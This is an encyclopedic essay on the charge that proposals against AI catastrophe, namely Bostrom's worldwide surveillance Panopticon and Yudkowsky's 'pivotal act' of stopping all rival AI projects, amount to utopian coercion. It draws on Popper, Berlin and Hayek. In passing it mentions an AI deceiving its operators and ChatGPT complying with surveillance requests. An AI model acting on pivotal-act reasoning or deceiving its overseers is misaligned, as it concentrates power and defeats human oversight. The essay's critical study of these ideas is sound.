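# Surveillance, pivotal acts and world government against AI risk: the charge of utopian coercion

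## The anti-utopian argument of Popper, Berlin and Hayek

The charge of utopian coercion is an objection to certain proposals for protecting humanity from dangerous technology, especially advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers on catastrophic risk hold that such technology may require surveillance of the whole world's population, a forcible halt to rival AI projects, or a world government. These are forms of preventive control, meaning surveillance, policing or force that stops a catastrophe before anyone has caused it. Critics answer that these proposals resemble the totalitarian politics of the twentieth century, in which rulers set one supreme goal above everything else and excused whatever they did to reach it. Defenders of preventive control reject the comparison because they want to avert a disaster, not create a perfect society.

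The critics draw mainly on three émigré writers who were responding to Nazism and Soviet communism. Karl Popper (1902–1994) was an Austrian philosopher of science, Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) an Austrian economist, and Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997) a Riga-born historian of ideas at Oxford. Popper called the political books he wrote in New Zealand his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. All three defended what is now called the anti-utopian argument, that remaking society to fit one ideal leads to coercion and violence. They reached it by different routes, and the differences matter when the argument is applied to a proposal that none of them had in mind.

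### From blueprint to violence

Popper made his case first in chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and again, more compactly, in *Utopia and Violence*, a lecture he gave in Brussels in June 1947. His target was a piece of reasoning that sounds like common sense. An action is rational if it serves an end. A rational politician must therefore settle the final end first, which means the ideal state, and only afterwards look for the means. Popper thought many people who accept this would be astonished to learn where it leads. Put together, the two texts give six steps:

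1. Science cannot settle ultimate ends. Physics can tell an engineer how to build a plough or an atomic bomb, but no amount of physics will tell him that he ought to.
2. People go on holding different ends, and their quarrels about the ideal society partly resemble religious quarrels.
3. A blueprint for a whole society can serve only one of these ideals. Whoever means to build from it must win over the people with rival ideals or else crush them.
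4. The building takes longer than one ruler's life, and ideals change in the meantime. If the builders let the aim change too, the steps they have already taken may lead away from the new one. To hold the aim still, they resort to propaganda, censorship and the destruction of all opposition.
5. Rebuilding a society hurts many people for years, so the rulers must make themselves deaf to complaints. In silencing the unreasonable ones they silence the reasonable ones as well, and with them goes their only means of finding out whether the plan works.
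6. The distant goal excuses the suffering. One generation's misery becomes the price of happiness for later generations, and with enough later generations on the other side of the scale no price looks too high.

Popper rejected the idea that one generation may be sacrificed for the happiness of later ones. Every generation is transient, he argued, and each has an equal right to consideration. Neither the amount of happiness promised nor the number of people who would benefit strengthens the case for the sacrifice. Anyone who applied the principle consistently would have to sacrifice each future period to the one after it, so no generation would ever enjoy the promised happiness.

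*Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism*, a commentary that restates the lecture as numbered premises, takes its conclusion to be the modest one that utopian politics tends towards violence, not that it always ends there. It also finds a leap in the argument from wanting to keep an aim constant to using force to do so. Popper shortened the leap by counting propaganda and the suppression of criticism as violence, which stretches the word considerably. Some utopians also have no finished design. They think of progress as a frontier that moves as people approach it, so they have no reason to stop anyone's opinions from changing. Popper's argument is therefore strongest against people who have a fixed design and the power to impose it, and it weakens as either diminishes.

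### Utopian and piecemeal engineering

Popper opposed what he called utopian engineering, which meant rebuilding a whole society according to a blueprint. He favored piecemeal engineering, meaning small, testable and reversible reforms aimed at particular evils. His examples in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* are health and unemployment insurance, arbitration courts, budgets that counter a depression, and changes to schooling. When such a reform goes wrong, the damage is limited and fairly easy to repair. People also agree on these reforms more easily, because those who suffer from an existing evil can describe it to everyone else, whereas nobody has lived in the ideal society. Popper therefore gave relieving misery priority over pursuing happiness. He did not reject ideals, and he pointed out that many things once dismissed as impossible, such as civil peace within a state, have come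 about.

The contrast rests on a theory of learning. Popper imagined a utopian engineer objecting that small experiments teach nothing, since socialism in one isolated village would show little about socialism in a modern country. Popper agreed about the village but thought the engineer was wrong to assume that an experiment must rebuild a whole society, however small. A new tax, a new penal reform or a new kind of life insurance is also an experiment, and it takes place under normal conditions, with the rest of society still in place. Changing one institution at a time lets reformers see what each change did, which they cannot do if they change everything at once. After so many sacrifices, reformers who attempt wholesale change, and the powerful interests that have grown up around the project, also have strong reasons not to examine the results.

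Popper acknowledged that mechanical engineers sometimes plan a complicated machine, or an entire factory, as a whole. He replied that they can do so because earlier engineers had already made the mistakes on smaller machines and older factories. No comparable experience exists for whole societies.

Popper's extreme case was Plato's *Republic*, where the philosopher-rulers ask for a clean canvas before they start to paint, and get it by sending every citizen over the age of ten out of the city. Popper objected that the reformers' own standards and the institutions that keep them alive belong to the society they propose to wipe out. He read early Soviet history as a demonstration of this. After "war communism" had ended in economic collapse, Lenin brought back money, markets and some private property, and began a new round of reform from there.

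All of this presupposes that somebody survives a mistake to correct it. Popper knew that this might not hold. In the 1947 lecture he warned that the new weapons might destroy civilization, perhaps within a decade of the war's end, and when he reprinted the text he added a note moving the date to the second decade. But he did not ask how trial and error could work if the first error might leave nobody to correct it, which is the largest gap in his theory for a debate about catastrophic technology.

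### Berlin's eggs and omelette

Popper attributed to Lenin the proverb that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Berlin used the same image in a short statement of his beliefs from 1994, which Schneiderman (2014) quotes. He wrote that the search for a single ideal, true for all humanity, invariably leads to coercion and then to bloodshed: "eggs are broken, but the omelette is not in sight". All that remains, he wrote, is more eggs, meaning human lives, ready to be broken. The proverb assumes that a known harm brings a known benefit. In Berlin's version the harm is immediate and the benefit never arrives, and those in charge can always explain its absence by saying that not enough has been sacrificed yet.

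The image rests on Berlin's value pluralism, the view that genuine human values are many, that they conflict, and that no single scale ranks them for everyone. More equality may mean less liberty, more security may leave less room for self-expression, and strict justice may leave less room for compassion. Berlin insisted that nobody can have all of these in full, even in theory. He went further than Popper, whose argument allows that one ideal might be right and that people merely lack a method for proving it. If Berlin was right, no such ideal exists, and a wiser ruler with perfect information would be no better placed to impose one. People would still have to weigh values against each other, bargain and compromise. Berlin conceded that idealistic young people would find this uninspiring.

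Berlin's "invariably" is too strong. Monks and pacifists have believed in a single ideal for humanity without forcing it on their neighbours. Such belief leads to coercion when the believers also hold power. Pluralism also does not determine how much liberty a society should give up for a given amount of safety. It implies only that the loss of liberty is real and that no argument can eliminate it. Survival is hard to treat as just one of Berlin's many values, since a person has to be alive to enjoy the others, and Berlin himself allowed for extreme measures in desperate situations.

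### Hayek on planning and power

Popper and Berlin explain why someone with a blueprint for an ideal society would want to use force. Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) describes how a democracy with decent intentions might also come to use force if it adopts central economic planning, in which one authority directs a nation's resources.

Voters may all want a plan for the "common welfare" without agreeing on what the plan should achieve. Hayek compared them to people who commit to travelling together before choosing a destination, and who may all end up on a journey most of them do not want. A parliament cannot write a coherent plan by amending it clause by clause, so it hands the work to experts. The experts must then decide whose needs come first, and they inevitably impose their own ranking.

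Their decisions also differ in kind from ordinary law. Under what Hayek called the Rule of Law, a government binds itself to rules it announces beforehand, so people can foresee how it will use its power and plan accordingly. A highway code contains such rules, unlike an order telling a driver which road to take. No general rule can settle how many pigs farmers should raise, which coal mines should stay open or what boots should cost, so a planning board needs discretionary power to decide case by case. In Hayek's view, elections do not solve this problem, because power is arbitrary unless it is limited, even when voters confer it.

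Hayek argued that planning increases power as well as moving it from company boards to the public. Power that many people had exercised separately is "infinitely heightened" when a single body holds it, since nobody in a competitive economy could command even a fraction of what the planning board commands. A chapter of the book, *Why the Worst Get on Top*, considers who would end up using this power. It starts from the hope that decent people might run a total system decently. Hayek thought people with scruples would avoid the many posts in such a system that require intimidation, deception and spying, and the readiness to do bad things "becomes a path to promotion and power".

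In the same chapter, Hayek observed that people find it easier to agree on a negative programme, such as hatred of an enemy, than on any positive task, and that would-be dictators make use of this. Popper, by contrast, had found it reassuring that people agree more readily about evils than about ideals. Both can be right, because a shared fear may unite people who have nothing else in common and also give whoever speaks for it a great deal of freedom to act.

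Such a system also discourages doubt. A plan rests on beliefs about facts as well as on values, and a government that wants wholehearted support has to protect both from doubt. Hayek cited a report by the British socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb that in Soviet enterprises, expressing any public doubt about a plan while the work was under way counted as disloyalty.

All these difficulties grow with scale. The wider the area, the fewer values its inhabitants share, and the more a central authority must rely on force. Hayek expected international economic planning to mean a small group ruling everyone else. He thought an international body could be just if it kept order and enforced formal rules to which nations had agreed, but he objected to one that directed what people did within those rules.

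The book's predictions have a mixed record. Britain nationalized coal, railways and steel within a few years of its publication and kept holding free elections, though Hayek could answer that this fell well short of planning the whole economy. He also acknowledged a limit to his argument, since a general in charge of a campaign has one supreme goal and need not balance the competing wants of a population. An agency whose only task was to stop one technology would resemble the general more than the planning board, so the argument about ranking people's needs would apply to it less. The arguments about concentrated power and the people it attracts would still apply in full, and Hayek accepted a single purpose for a free society only in war and other temporary disasters.

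### Four strands

Four separate claims run through all this, and a given proposal may be open to one of them and safe from the rest.

One part of the argument is that if a *single overriding goal* outranks every other, nothing limits the means. This is Berlin's main point and the last of Popper's six steps. Hayek put it in general form, arguing that where "the good of the whole" is the only criterion, there is nothing a consistent believer must refuse to do.

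Another part of the argument concerns *certainty about the future*. Rulers who demand sacrifices now must claim to know what the sacrifices will bring. Popper thought nobody could have such knowledge about the course of history. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his reasoning, what people know affects what they do, and nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow, so nobody can predict the course of events that depend on those discoveries. This counts against prophecies about where history as a whole is going. It is weaker against conditional forecasts such as "if someone builds this, that will probably follow", and warnings about technology are usually conditional.

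The argument about *concentrated power* applies whatever the goal. Hayek's planners may have excellent aims and still hold unlimited discretion, attract unscrupulous staff and stop hearing criticism. A sceptic can therefore share all the planners' fears and still object to the institution.

The remaining strand is *irreversibility*, which comes from Popper's account of learning. A reform that people can undo is an experiment. But a system may last long after the reasons for it have gone if it silences its critics, gives powerful interests a stake in its survival and leaves nobody outside it strong enough to intervene.

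Applied to AI, the charge combines all four. Critics say that advocates of preventive control put humanity's survival above every other value and claim to know what unbuilt machines would do. They also say that these advocates would give a few officials or a single AI project the power to watch and stop everyone else, under arrangements that might be impossible to dismantle if the forecast proved wrong. With all future generations at stake, critics argue, no present sacrifice would look too large. Defenders reply that they have no blueprint for anyone's life. They argue that people who disagree about nearly everything else can agree that they do not want to die in a catastrophe, and that an open society may defend itself against those who would destroy it. They can cite Popper, who saw no reason why an international police force should fail to suppress aggression between nations, and who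 wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that a fairly concrete and realizable end may justify temporary measures that a more distant ideal never could.

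## Bostrom's case for worldwide surveillance

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the best-known case for monitoring the world's entire population. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article in *Global Policy*, he asked how humanity could survive an invention too destructive for ordinary policing and diplomacy to contain. He concluded that governments might have to monitor everyone continuously, and that some authority might need the power to make every government do so. Several news outlets reported this as a proposal. Bostrom denies that it was one, and his wording offers some support for both readings.

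### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray balls are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent things. Bostrom admits that the picture is too simple, since inventors get some clues about what they are about to draw, and many of them draw at once, hoping for money, fame and citations.

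Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, during a walk he took while annoyed by a newspaper report that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, a metal object and a battery.

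In this "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Perhaps he and Einstein convince President Roosevelt to close the physics departments. Some of the expelled students then guess the reason, and physicists abroad make the discovery independently. After a few cities are destroyed, governments confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

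Each bomb in the story ruins only one city, but among billions of people a few hundred would each set one off, whether from hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity. Together they could destroy civilization without coordinating, even if none of them could do it alone. Bostrom calls the few actors who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual".

### What the hypothesis claims

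Loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic ...".

The semi-anarchic default condition is today's world order, which Bostrom describes by three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, even crimes that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes. No dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary widely, with many people acting largely from self-interest and a few belonging to the apocalyptic residual.

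Bostrom also defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts longer than a decade. Fifteen percent is now about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom set the bar below extinction because he thinks a disaster of this size could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. The charge of utopian coercion fits him less well as a result. The utopians Popper criticized excused present suffering by appealing to the happiness of later generations, while Bostrom's argument can rest on protecting the same people who would be watched.

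Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis would be hard to refute because it sets no date, so a hundred safe years would prove little about the next invention. Bostrom thinks the strength of the reason for wanting surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he never estimates that probability.

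He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use a devastating technology | "Safe first strike": one nuclear power can disarm another before it retaliates | Global governance |
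| 2b | Great numbers of people each gain from doing a little damage | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that even well-coordinated people overlook | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter | More caution, provided that nobody less cautious follows |

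A Type-1 vulnerability depends on how destructive a technology is as well as how easy it is to obtain. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same five could make a germ that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. He notes that both Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. He also cites the 1954 Castle Bravo test as a precedent for hidden risks. American scientists expected the bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction.

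### Why lesser measures do not satisfy him

One of several alternatives to surveillance that Bostrom considers is giving up technology altogether, which would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe, his term for extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object to counting stagnation as an existential catastrophe. They point out that this definition would make a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress a worst-case outcome, like extinction in a nuclear war. Bostrom does rely on a positive picture of the future here, but he could drop it and still reject a worldwide end to invention as impractical.

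Bostrom prefers selective restraint. Under what he calls differential technological development, researchers and funders slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. They might avoid laser methods of enriching uranium and work on ways to detect disease outbreaks. This gains time, but it helps little if destruction remains permanently easier than protection.

Changing people's motives looks weak too, at least against Type-1 threats. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from them by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many willing destroyers a future technology would require. The number could be anywhere from one to thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the residual reduces it by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the requirement could fall anywhere across four orders, the chance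 of devastation drops by 0.3 divided by 4, or about 7.5 percentage points. Motives matter more where only a few states hold the dangerous power. The option of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between two countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

Limiting access to dangerous technology fails in the scenarios that worry Bostrom most. Censorship cannot stop someone else from making the same discovery, and no government can restrict access to materials as common as glass, metal and batteries. The threat of punishment also cannot deter people who are willing to die.

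This reasoning depends heavily on Bostrom's demand for a *general* solution. He rejects each of the other measures because it would fail against some imaginable technology. Surveillance also fails by that standard, since it cannot stop a government from launching a first strike, but he keeps it because he expects surveillance and global governance together to cover "most vulnerabilities". He does not ask how much the rejected measures would cover in combination, and for that reason other writers prefer resilience and distributed defenses to central control. Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial steps, such as requiring background checks in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own synthesis machines.

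The two capacities that remain are preventive policing, which would stop any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act, and global governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement they want to break. Some threats would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country without adequate controls would endanger everyone. Bostrom writes that a state which refused such controls because it valued personal freedom too highly, or because its constitution protected privacy, would be a "delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates.

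### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. The name recalls Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could see into every cell. In Bostrom's sketch, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If the activity looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who ignore repeated warnings may be arrested. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them, which includes most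 indoor spaces and vehicles. Encryption would not keep messages private, because the cameras could see keystrokes and screens.

The sketch includes safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and name tags until an investigation requires them. Both AI and human supervisors watch the officers. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that the system might send an anonymous clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens and pass it to the authorities only if at least ten think it needs investigating. Another footnote describes a smaller version, in which only people on a list "of heightened concern" wear tags.

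Bostrom calculates that if the cost of monitoring a person fell to about $140 per year, the world could monitor everybody for less than 1 percent of its GDP. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is an illustration, and he does not estimate what the tags, data centers and officers would cost. He adds that at this price the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

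### Innocents and plotters

Even if the tag's camera works perfectly, telling plotters from everybody else is hard because plotters are so rare. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable apocalyptic residual. One in a million is 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose the software catches all 8,000 and wrongly flags only one innocent person in 1,000. It then flags about eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter, so the chance that any particular suspect is guilty is about 0.1 percent.

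Bostrom predicts that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He also mentions jailing anyone who seems to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Among people right at that threshold, the ratio would be nearly the same, with 99 innocent prisoners for each guilty one. The imagined screen would imprison ten times as many innocent people per plotter. To bring the ratio down to a hundred to one, it would have to clear 9,999 of every 10,000 innocent people, and governments would still hold 800,000 innocent prisoners.

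In the Panopticon, though, an alert leads to a review, not straight to prison. If a second check had the same error rate and its mistakes were independent of the software's, it would reduce the eight million innocent suspects to 8,000, or one for each real plotter. The mistakes probably would not be independent, because the officer would see the same footage that misled the software. The tags also run all the time. If the software wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 every day, officers would receive eight million false alarms daily, and the average wearer would set one off about every three years. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take about 170,000 officers. A worldwide system could probably hire that many, but the burden would fall on the innocent people who repeatedly had to explain themselves.

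Setting the software to flag fewer people would spare many innocent suspects, but it would also let plotters through. A screen that caught 99 percent of the 8,000 plotters would miss 80. With easy nukes, that could mean 80 ruined cities. With a germ that one person could use to kill billions, missing a single plotter could be catastrophic. The threats that best support Bostrom's case for the Panopticon therefore require the lowest threshold for flagging people, which produces the most innocent suspects.

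### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build a surveillance system if they waited for a black ball to come into view. The system would take years to construct, while the warning might last only days or hours. For example, a laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anybody can use it to kill on a huge scale. Even decades of effort during the Cold War brought only limited disarmament, although both superpowers knew throughout that nuclear weapons might annihilate them.

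Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch it on. He quotes a 2013 warning by Sanchez that officials might use compulsory home cameras scrupulously for years, and that the cameras would then be hard to dismantle if worse people took over. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a cruder one begun in a panic. He adds that even if the project made totalitarianism more likely on balance, the risk "might be worth accepting" to protect against Type-1 threats.

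Bostrom hopes that structured transparency could guard against abuse. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each decision-maker would receive only the information they legitimately needed, with names and faces removed where possible. He thinks cryptography and machine learning might make such a system both effective and fairly resistant to abuse, though he leaves open how likely this is in practice. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) later defined the term more generally, as the extent to which a system follows predetermined standards about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. A dictator's system could meet this definition, so protection against abuse also depends on who sets the standards and who can change them. Requiring several permissions is also in tension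 with Bostrom's point that a response may have to come within hours, because anyone who can veto misuse can also delay the response.

On this reasoning, it would be too late to start building the system by the time such a danger was obvious to everyone. People would have to accept it based on a forecast, with no safe way to find out whether the forecast was wrong. Popper's complaint about irreversible reforms applies most to this part of Bostrom's argument, even though he has no ideal society in mind.

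### What Bostrom recommends

Futurism reported in 2019 that Bostrom considered mass government surveillance necessary to save humanity from its own technology. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, quoted his reply that his article "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it identified two features of the world order that would leave civilization exposed to a black ball, and what a general defense would require. At that year's TED conference he said mass surveillance had "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". Later, in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, he seemed amused that people accused him of advocating the freedom tag, since he had chosen the name for its Orwellian sound. He said his gut sympathies were with the punks against the state bureaucracy, but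 on reflection he was closer to agnostic about what would make the future go best.

The 2019 text supports much of this. Bostrom declines to judge the overall balance of arguments. He warns that he will say "almost nothing" about potential downsides because people already know them well, and that readers should not take his silence to mean they are weak. He does give them a paragraph, on despots who become safe from rebellion, people who grow bland and guarded because everything is on the record, and a world government that falls to a pernicious ideology and never allows an alternative. He claims to offer a *pro tanto* reason, meaning one that counts in favor of something but that other reasons may outweigh.

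Critics can also quote the box of policy implications at the head of the article, where Bostrom writes that a general defense against black balls that democratize mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases before the invention arrives. Bostrom and van der Merwe end *How vulnerable is the world?*, a 2021 version for general readers, by advising anyone with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes there may be the only way to stabilize civilization. They also call jailing a hundred innocents per plotter a civil rights violation, which makes it hard to read the remark about such jailings as an endorsement.

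The most troubling passage is about legitimacy. Bostrom writes that the global governance his argument supports need not be able to stabilize the world "using only fully legitimate means". Judged by the hypothesis alone, it would be satisfactory in theory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. He is describing what follows from a single consideration, and he explicitly allows that legitimacy may be attractive for other reasons. But concern about the black ball alone rules out very little, so any limit on the means has to come from values that he left outside the article. Hayek made the same complaint about using "the good of the whole" as the only criterion.

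Reports that Bostrom recommended building the Panopticon are wrong, but his own summary in *Cherwell* is too modest. In the article, he argues that the hypothesis should make people view stronger surveillance and global governance more favorably, and that they shouldn't wait for clear evidence. He also gives far more space to the benefits than to the dangers. Cremer and Kemp, who trace the dominant approach to existential risk largely to Bostrom's early work, accuse that approach of advocating "dangerous mitigation strategies" and worry that others could misuse its assumptions. The complaint about misuse is stronger, because a minister who wanted a surveillance program could take nearly everything she needed from the article and leave out the disclaimers.

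### AI in the argument

AI makes the Panopticon conceivable, since no government could hire enough people to watch eight billion video feeds. Bostrom has since described how AI surveillance could go wrong even without tags. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, he said that governments have collected phone calls and social media posts for decades but had enough analysts to read only a few people's messages. AI could assess everyone's political opinions at once, and a powerful regime that used it might make itself immune to overthrow. If a global surveillance dystopia were bad enough and could never be overthrown, he would count it as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Help with surveillance is already easy to get. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) found that ChatGPT complied with 33 of 55 direct requests for surveillance guidance, on topics such as infrastructure, monitoring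 code and how to profile individuals.

The 2019 article gives less attention to the dangers of AI than to those of nuclear or biological weapons. It lists AI with killer drones and atomically precise manufacturing among the technologies that states might be tempted to use destructively. A footnote discusses a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

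Bostrom classes the AI race as a Type-2a vulnerability, the kind he thinks domestic surveillance helps least with. Surveillance might even do harm, because the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that could effectively tax, conscript and propagandize their populations. His article therefore gives little support for monitoring the whole population to prevent a dangerous superintelligence, unless building one becomes easy enough for a small group to do in secret.

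Less advanced AI might bring back the Type-1 problem. In *The Cognitive Revolution* interview, Bostrom guessed that a black ball, if one exists, would most likely come from something that intermediate AI makes possible, such as a tool for designing biological weapons. In early 2026 he told Gulan Media that AI and biotechnology were still "at least a little bit off" from being able to destroy civilization. His typology implies that the remedy for the race itself is power over the few developers and states able to compete in it.

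## Pivotal acts: forcing every other AI project to stop

If only a few developers can build a dangerous superintelligence, one of them might try to stop the rest. Writers on AI safety call such a decisive action a pivotal act. They usually imagine the first group with a powerful and controllable AI using it to prevent anyone else from building an uncontrollable one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known argument that somebody will have to do this. Unlike Bostrom's surveillance system, which would belong to governments, a pivotal act could come from a private company.

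The term has a deliberately strict meaning. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the problem of making AI do what people intend), compares AI research to dealing cards from a deck. The aces are superintelligences, red if they turn out well and black if they turn out badly. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, but one that raised it from 50 to 51 percent would not, though it would be very welcome. Curing cancer doesn't count, because AI research would continue as before.

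### Why the first group would have to act

Yudkowsky set out his reasoning in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. He argues that beyond some level of ability, a misaligned AI would kill everyone, so its builders would get no second try. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He supposes that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too, followed by groups with less and less computing power. If all the big developers held back together, they would only delay this, unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide.

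A careful developer can't solve the problem by building something harmless. Yudkowsky writes that a sponge is very safe, but that building one does not prevent a careless rival from destroying the world six months later. The careful developer must therefore use its AI to stop everyone else while it still has few competitors.

Some of Yudkowsky's colleagues had hoped for a weak pivotal act, one that would end the danger using an AI too limited to be dangerous itself. He thinks no such act exists. If people could stop every AI project using roughly the abilities they already have, they could do it now. They can't, because the people they would have to stop are about as capable as they are. The act therefore needs an AI that can work out things its operators could not, and such an AI is safe only if somebody has already aligned it.

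Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". He says he does not advocate it, and that it would be needlessly difficult to do safely. He uses it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would take, because he expects every real candidate to remain too shocking to discuss in public. Although he disowns this particular act, he still maintains that somebody must do something nearly as forceful.

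### Critch on the cost of intending it

The idea was circulating before *AGI Ruin* appeared. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, wrote in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that he had heard the argument from dozens of people, at least a dozen of them serious. He objected to the act itself, because an AI that invades other people's property might also be deceiving its operators. His more original objection was that a laboratory does harm merely by planning such an act, years before it could carry one out.

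A plan to force every other AI project to stop may produce the reckless race it was meant to end. A laboratory with this plan has to hire people who will tolerate its hostility towards the rest of the world, and other institutions stop trusting it. As it grows, its staff begin to suspect that newcomers will betray the plan. Employees leave and talk, so competitors learn that the laboratory is willing to attack them, and they speed up their own work out of fear. If the laboratory does get a powerful AI, it will be under pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can shut it down.

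Critch also thinks the argument is invalid. He accepts that unaligned AGI could kill everyone, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them probably will. But he denies that the first group must therefore attack the others, because this wrongly assumes that the group has to do everything itself. Long before it has AGI, a company will probably develop surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

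Critch still agrees that humanity should have some way to destroy AI hardware by force in an emergency, for example if an irresponsible country were building AGI unsafely. But he objects to AGI developers being the ones who prepare it.

In June 2022, after reading *AGI Ruin*, Critch proposed an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. The world might still need a drastic change of course, but many states and companies could each carry out part of it. He imagined an "AI immune system", with a much more secure internet and a network of devices that would physically shut down equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but he calls it a pivotal process if various countries and firms design, build and install the parts separately. He thinks a process is safer because it can happen "in a piecemeal fashion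 that doesn't change the whole world at once", though he does not promise that the coordination will succeed.

The wording recalls Popper's piecemeal engineering, but the resemblance is only partial, because installing a worldwide shutdown network one country at a time still carries out a single large design. The process does add consent, since each country can examine its part first, refuse it, or perhaps switch it off later.

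### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky asked Critch who would run the shutdown network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He described the operator as a global dictatorship and wondered whether it would stay friendly to its citizens. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are frightening, and that a proposal can sound milder just because it is vague. In response to the suggestion that humanity as a whole should acquire the means to destroy hardware, he told Critch to try something much easier first and get a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses or bacteria more dangerous in order to study them.

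The questions about the network are fair, and Critch does not answer them in his sketch. They also count against Yudkowsky's own position, because a laboratory that stopped every rival by itself would face the same questions, with fewer people able to ask them.

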